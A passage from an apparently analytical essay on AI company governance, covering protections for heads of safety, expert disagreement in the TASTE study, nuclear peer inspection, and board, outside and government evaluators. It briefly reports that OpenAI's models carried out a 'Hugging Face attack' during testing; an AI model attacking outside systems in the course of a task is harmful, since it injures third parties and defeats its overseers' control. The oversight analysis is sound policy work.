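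The federal bill would not use SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. Tech Policy Press reports that the bill's supporters tried in June to attach similar rules to the annual defence bill, but Congress does not appear to have passed them by early December 2026. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but warn that it could still fail to protect outside evaluators and employees who report violations of state AI law.

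No case under SB 53's whistleblower section is publicly known. We can infer little from this, because the law is less than a year old and a successful internal report would normally remain secret. Employees have used older laws. In 2024, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of investments, that the company's agreements discouraged staff from talking to regulators.

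### How banks protect their chief risk officers

A whistleblower law helps after a company has retaliated. Banks try to prevent retaliation by making it hard to dismiss the chief risk officer, who leads the staff that challenge risky business. Under European Union law, a large bank's management cannot remove its head of risk without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role. Since 2015, guidelines from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, have called for the board or its risk committee to approve the dismissal, and also for the bank to announce it publicly and discuss the reasons with its regulator.

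A British case shows why regulators wanted this. HBOS, a large bank, dismissed its head of regulatory risk, Paul Moore, in the mid-2000s after he warned that it was selling too aggressively. HBOS said he lost his job in a reorganisation, and an inquiry it commissioned from the accountants KPMG supported the bank. The public learned of Moore's warnings only after HBOS almost collapsed in 2008, though he may not have foreseen exactly what went wrong.

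Strong risk officers seem to help. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found in 2013 that American banks whose risk managers had more independence and standing before the financial crisis made fewer bad loans and performed better during it. But cautious banks may be more likely to appoint strong risk officers, so the officers may not explain all of the difference. Protections for a risk officer also don't help while the post is vacant. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022, and it failed in March 2023.

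AI companies could copy most of this arrangement. At OpenAI, the SSC could approve any decision to appoint or dismiss the head of safety systems, who now works under a vice president. But a bank's regulator can also question a suspicious dismissal and put pressure on the bank. No American agency has that sort of power over AI companies, so the reasons for a dismissal might never be disclosed beyond the board.

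Protecting only the head of safety would not have helped Korbak, Balesni or Wang, so the board could also review the dismissal of any safety employee who had formally raised a concern in the previous year. Leike's team complained of losing computing power before OpenAI closed the team, so the board would also need to approve large budget cuts and changes in who the safety staff report to.

### Safety staff whom nobody could remove

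Robert Michels would have distrusted this solution. He argued that union members could not replace officials who understood the work better than anyone else. Safety staff with secure jobs could become similarly hard to replace, because they would know more than the directors, choose which tests counted, and help select their own successors. If they could also block releases, a small group of experts would control a very powerful technology without answering to anyone.

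Safety staff might use that power badly without being dishonest. They tend to read the same work and know one another, so a whole team can share a mistaken idea of what is dangerous. They can also be too relaxed, as seems to have happened when staff let the ExploitGym test continue. A head of safety who gets the blame for a disaster but no credit for a useful product has an incentive to keep asking for more tests. Delay can also do harm by keeping a helpful medical model from patients or letting a less careful competitor get ahead.

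Directors could not detect excessive caution just by counting false alarms. Suppose that one model in 20 is dangerous, and that a capable head of safety blocks 90% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones. The proportion of blocked models that are actually safe is

(0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.81

So this person would be wrong about four out of five of the models they blocked, but might still be worth keeping if a dangerous release would do enough damage. An impatient board could easily dismiss someone good, but a promise never to dismiss anyone would prevent the board from removing someone bad.

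A fixed term for the head of safety is a compromise. The head of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. Fifteen years is much too long for AI, where someone appointed in 2023 might already be out of date. A single term of three or four years would let the head of safety displease the chief executive without worrying about reappointment, and would limit how long the company had to live with a poor choice. But the head of safety might still want to please a future employer. Part of their pay could depend on not joining a rival for a year after leaving, which would be easier to arrange in California than a ban on joining one.

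If only the board can dismiss the head of safety, that person can still be removed, but not by the executives whose plans they assess. The grounds should include poor judgement as well as misconduct, so that the board can remove someone who is honest but bad at the job. As with a head of internal audit, the protection depends on the board's independence, so at Anthropic the directors elected by the trust should make the decision. These directors would usually hear management's side first, so they should interview the head of safety before voting.

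Publishing the reasons for a dismissal would let other people judge the board. Companies generally don't do this because they fear lawsuits, and sometimes because they want to protect the employee's privacy or the company's secrets. OpenAI could have given its three researchers written reasons in private, let the SSC examine the evidence, and published a short account with the details the researchers agreed to release. If they had leaked a model's design, the account would have strengthened OpenAI's case without revealing the design. The remaining staff would also have learned which conversations with outsiders could get them fired.

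## Can overseers judge work that few people understand?

A board that can dismiss a head of safety for poor judgement must be able to recognise it. Most directors of AI companies come from business, finance or government, and they depend on insiders to tell them what a model can do. Boards could appoint experts, but experts usually come from the same small circle as the people they would check. They may have friends at the company, own shares in a competitor or hope to work for either, and they may also accept the company's assumptions about which dangers matter.

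Hatheway writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that most researchers who could evaluate the most advanced systems work for the companies building them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Academics often need a company's computing power for their research. It is also increasingly difficult to understand why models do what they do, according to Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits of AI developers (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

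The pool of qualified overseers is small outside the companies too. Paul Christiano, for example, has worked at OpenAI, served as a trustee of Anthropic's trust and now helps oversee OpenAI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about AI catastrophes. Evaluators with these ties are unlikely to carelessly approve a dangerous model, but they may all look for the same few dangers.

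### How often do safety researchers agree?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) set out to test whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research. They needed reliable human judgements to compare the models with, but these were hard to get.

The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, starting from 93 that people had written for an Anthropic fellowship. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety then scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it alone, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

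Baig and colleagues found that, before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Discussion did not improve agreement overall, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clear, at 68%, only where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, which happened in less than a fifth of the comparisons.

For the final test, they kept 92 pairs in which one strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimated that other researchers would pick the same proposal 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%. Experts therefore disagreed about a fifth of the time, even on pairs chosen for being clear.

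The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. Nearly all the others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did about as well as guessing, although those two were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points, so the test cannot reliably rank the models. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with people, but none of the models they tested could have replaced a board's human advisers on questions like these.

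The test may make both people and models look worse than they are. A reader who commented on *TASTE* online worked out that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal. Choosing a research project also differs from deciding whether to release a model, because directors making a release decision would have test results and usually more time.

More time would settle only some of the disagreements, though. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one did not know about earlier work. But the largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI systems would behave. A decision to release a model often depends on the same sort of forecast. Another 21% of the disagreements arose because the researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently.

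Experts can also agree and be wrong. All ten researchers came from two organisations in the AI safety field, and people who learned from the same teachers can make the same mistake. If five experts are each right 77% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will be right about 92% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, five are no better than one. A board therefore gains more from a second adviser with a different background than from one in the same circle.

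### What experts did on bank boards

Banks give some idea of what happens when directors do understand the business. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, studied American banks around the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk and did slightly better before the crisis, but did much worse during it.

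The experts seem to have supported the extra risk because it looked good for shareholders at the time. Minton and colleagues found that the results were not explained by powerful chief executives picking compliant experts to approve their plans. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members’ Professional Background on Banks’ Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) similarly found that more expertise on the supervisory board went with more risk and no better performance at 200 small German cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009. This may be because the business people on those boards were overconfident.

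These are correlations, and banks that planned to take risks may have looked for directors who understood them. Still, the results contrast with Ellul and Yerramilli's finding that banks with strong, independent risk managers came through the crisis better. Both groups understood finance, but the risk managers' job was to limit losses, while the directors' job was to serve shareholders. An expert's role matters as much as their knowledge. An AI expert who joins a board to help the company grow may approve a gamble that would have frightened an amateur.

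### How nuclear operators inspect one another

Experts in the small field of American nuclear power have been checking one another's work for more than 45 years. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspection teams combine permanent staff with engineers and managers on loan from other companies' plants. They spend a week or two watching people work, report to the chief executive of the company that operates the plant, and grade the plant.

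Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains why operators put up with this. Another serious accident anywhere might have ended the industry, so each company had reason to care how the others ran their plants. INPO also told chief executives each other's grades at a private yearly meeting, which embarrassed those with the lowest grades. The industry's insurer took the grades into account too. Because INPO kept its reports confidential, plant staff could be more open with its inspectors than with the government's.

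Peer pressure did not always work by itself. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company acted only after the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, closed the plant in 1987. The regulator had learned that operators were sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company a harsh assessment that blamed senior management, and the chief executive and president soon left.

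American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the 1990s than in 1980. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, although the government tightened its own rules over the same period. But inspectors from the same profession can share a blind spot. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. Both INPO and the regulator had missed the damage for years.

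As with nuclear operators, a disaster at one AI company would probably bring restrictions on all of them. But nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate areas and had few secrets to keep from one another. OpenAI probably wouldn't let Google's engineers study its unreleased models, so an AI version of INPO would need to rely mainly on permanent staff. It would also need the backing of somebody who could stop a company that ignored its findings.

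### Staff and advisers who work for the board

The simplest remedy for an AI company is to give its directors their own experts. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this would make the directors more likely to be informed without changing anyone's formal authority.

Financial auditing offers a good precedent. Since 2002, American law has let the audit committee of a listed company hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company has to pay them what the committee thinks appropriate. An AI company could give its safety committee the same right. The committee would choose the advisers and set their pay, and the advisers could see whatever the directors were entitled to see. Ten researchers at $1 million a year each would cost $10 million a year, or 1% of what the OpenAI Foundation pledged to give away in a year.

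Advisers would be particularly useful if they disagreed in front of the directors. A director who reads a single summary that the advisers have agreed on can do little except accept it. If one adviser argues for a release and another argues against it, the director can see which facts they dispute and ask for evidence on those. Juries decide technical cases in roughly this way, though they sometimes decide them badly.

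But advisers can only help a board that wants to hear their findings. From the 1970s the US Congress had its own expert staff, the Office of Technology Assessment, under a board split evenly between the two parties. A new majority closed it in 1995 to save money. A company's directors could drop their advisers just as easily after an unwelcome report, and a chief executive who chose most of the directors might encourage them to. Advisers would also need to be barred from taking a job at the company soon after advising the board, because the prospect of one might bias their advice.

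### Outside evaluators with guaranteed access

Outside evaluators do not depend on the board in this way, and they have become popular with politicians and companies. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has since given the leading developers until 31 December to hire external auditors.

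Most current proposals have the government decide who is qualified. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes the July version of a federal bill, since revised, in which a new Commerce Department official would license and supervise private evaluators. California has already passed two laws of this kind. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), from Random Lengths News, reports that one creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

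A licence does not settle who picks and pays a particular company's evaluator. Anthropic has proposed a bill under which companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. This duty is valuable because the company could not hide the finding. But the payment rule is weak, because a company that dislikes an honest report can pay for it in full and hire another evaluator the next year.

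In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a different system on a random group of these factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, it is hard to say how much each one contributed. There are so few AI companies and qualified evaluators that random assignment might not be practical, but a central fund would be.

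Evaluators also need a right to see what they ask for. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face attack but chose which weeks they could study. A legal right of access would have to cover unreleased models, internal messages and staff, or a company could comply and still hide the decisions that mattered. Even with that right, evaluators may be unable to see some information. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

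Even an evaluator with full access may not change what a company does. Miranda Bogen, who once led Meta's work on responsible AI and now works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) also reports that she and her co-authors have warned that companies could capture their evaluators. They also think industry proposals, which mostly concern catastrophes, may miss harms to civil rights.

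### Government evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, would go further and station government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of three serious bills before Congress. The evaluators would test models before internal use and before release. The earlier tests would matter in cases like the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's models carried out during testing. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

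Here the government would choose the experts, and companies could not replace a strict one. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, does not specify who would pay the evaluators or which records they could open. Taxpayers could pay, or Congress could charge the companies a compulsory fee, as it does with nuclear operators. Gottheimer's rival bill is a useful guide on access. It would give the National Security Agency the models themselves and information about their training, safety tests and release plans.

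The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a government team could test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five leading companies to examine. But it also warns that a requirement to test every model is only as strong as the agency's capacity to do it. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at around $200,000 a year, far less than a good AI researcher can earn at the companies. If the agency falls behind, it has to either delay safe models or let untested ones through. Gottheimer's bill would generally let untested models through, because a company could release its model if the government missed the deadline.

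Evaluators who spend years inside a company may also come to see things its way. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and he found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks they examined. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tries to prevent this by letting the inspectors it stations at each plant stay no more than seven years. Seven years would be far too long at an AI company, where one or two might be about right.

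Politics is another danger. In June 2026 the government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, a few months after banning the company from the Pentagon. An administration could use safety evaluators to punish a company it disliked, or ignore their warnings about one it favoured. Published standards and a right to appeal to a court would help protect companies from such punishment but do little about ignored warnings.

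| | Board's own advisers | Outside evaluators | Government evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The directors | The company, from those with a licence, unless the law assigns them | A federal agency |
| Who pays them | The company, at a rate the directors set | The company, or preferably a central fund | Taxpayers, or the companies through a compulsory fee |
| What they may see | Whatever the directors may see | Whatever a law or contract guarantees | Models before internal use, plus any records the law covers |
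| Main weakness | Directors can ignore or dismiss them | They may fear losing the next contract | Slow hiring and political pressure |

AI companies can use more than one of these options. A board could hire advisers right away, while most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, and it may not pass.

### Questions that do not need an expert

Some of the most important questions about an AI company are not technical. In 2023, for example, any careful person could have checked Mira Murati's account of what Sam Altman told her about a safety review. Such a person could also check whether staff ran a promised test, who saw a warning, and whether a director had a stake in a supplier. For these questions, a retired judge or experienced investigator may be more useful than another AI researcher.

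But directors should not rely on their impression of the person in front of them. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of many experiments and found that people correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It is safer to compare what a leader said with documents and with what other people remember.

A leader can also mislead a board without saying anything false. For example, a leader can truthfully say that a model passed all its safety tests when the tests were too easy, and only an expert is likely to notice. Directors can reduce this problem by having the safety staff write down, before testing begins, which results would stop a release. An expert still has to judge whether those limits are sensible, but any director can later see whether the model exceeded a limit or whether somebody changed one after the results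 came in. There may be a good reason for a change, and the directors can ask for it.

An expert may be able to estimate that a model has a 1% chance of helping someone cause a disaster, but that skill does not give them a better claim than others to decide whether 1% is acceptable. Safety researchers disagree among themselves about how much risk to accept, and most of the people who would bear the risk work for neither the company nor its evaluators.
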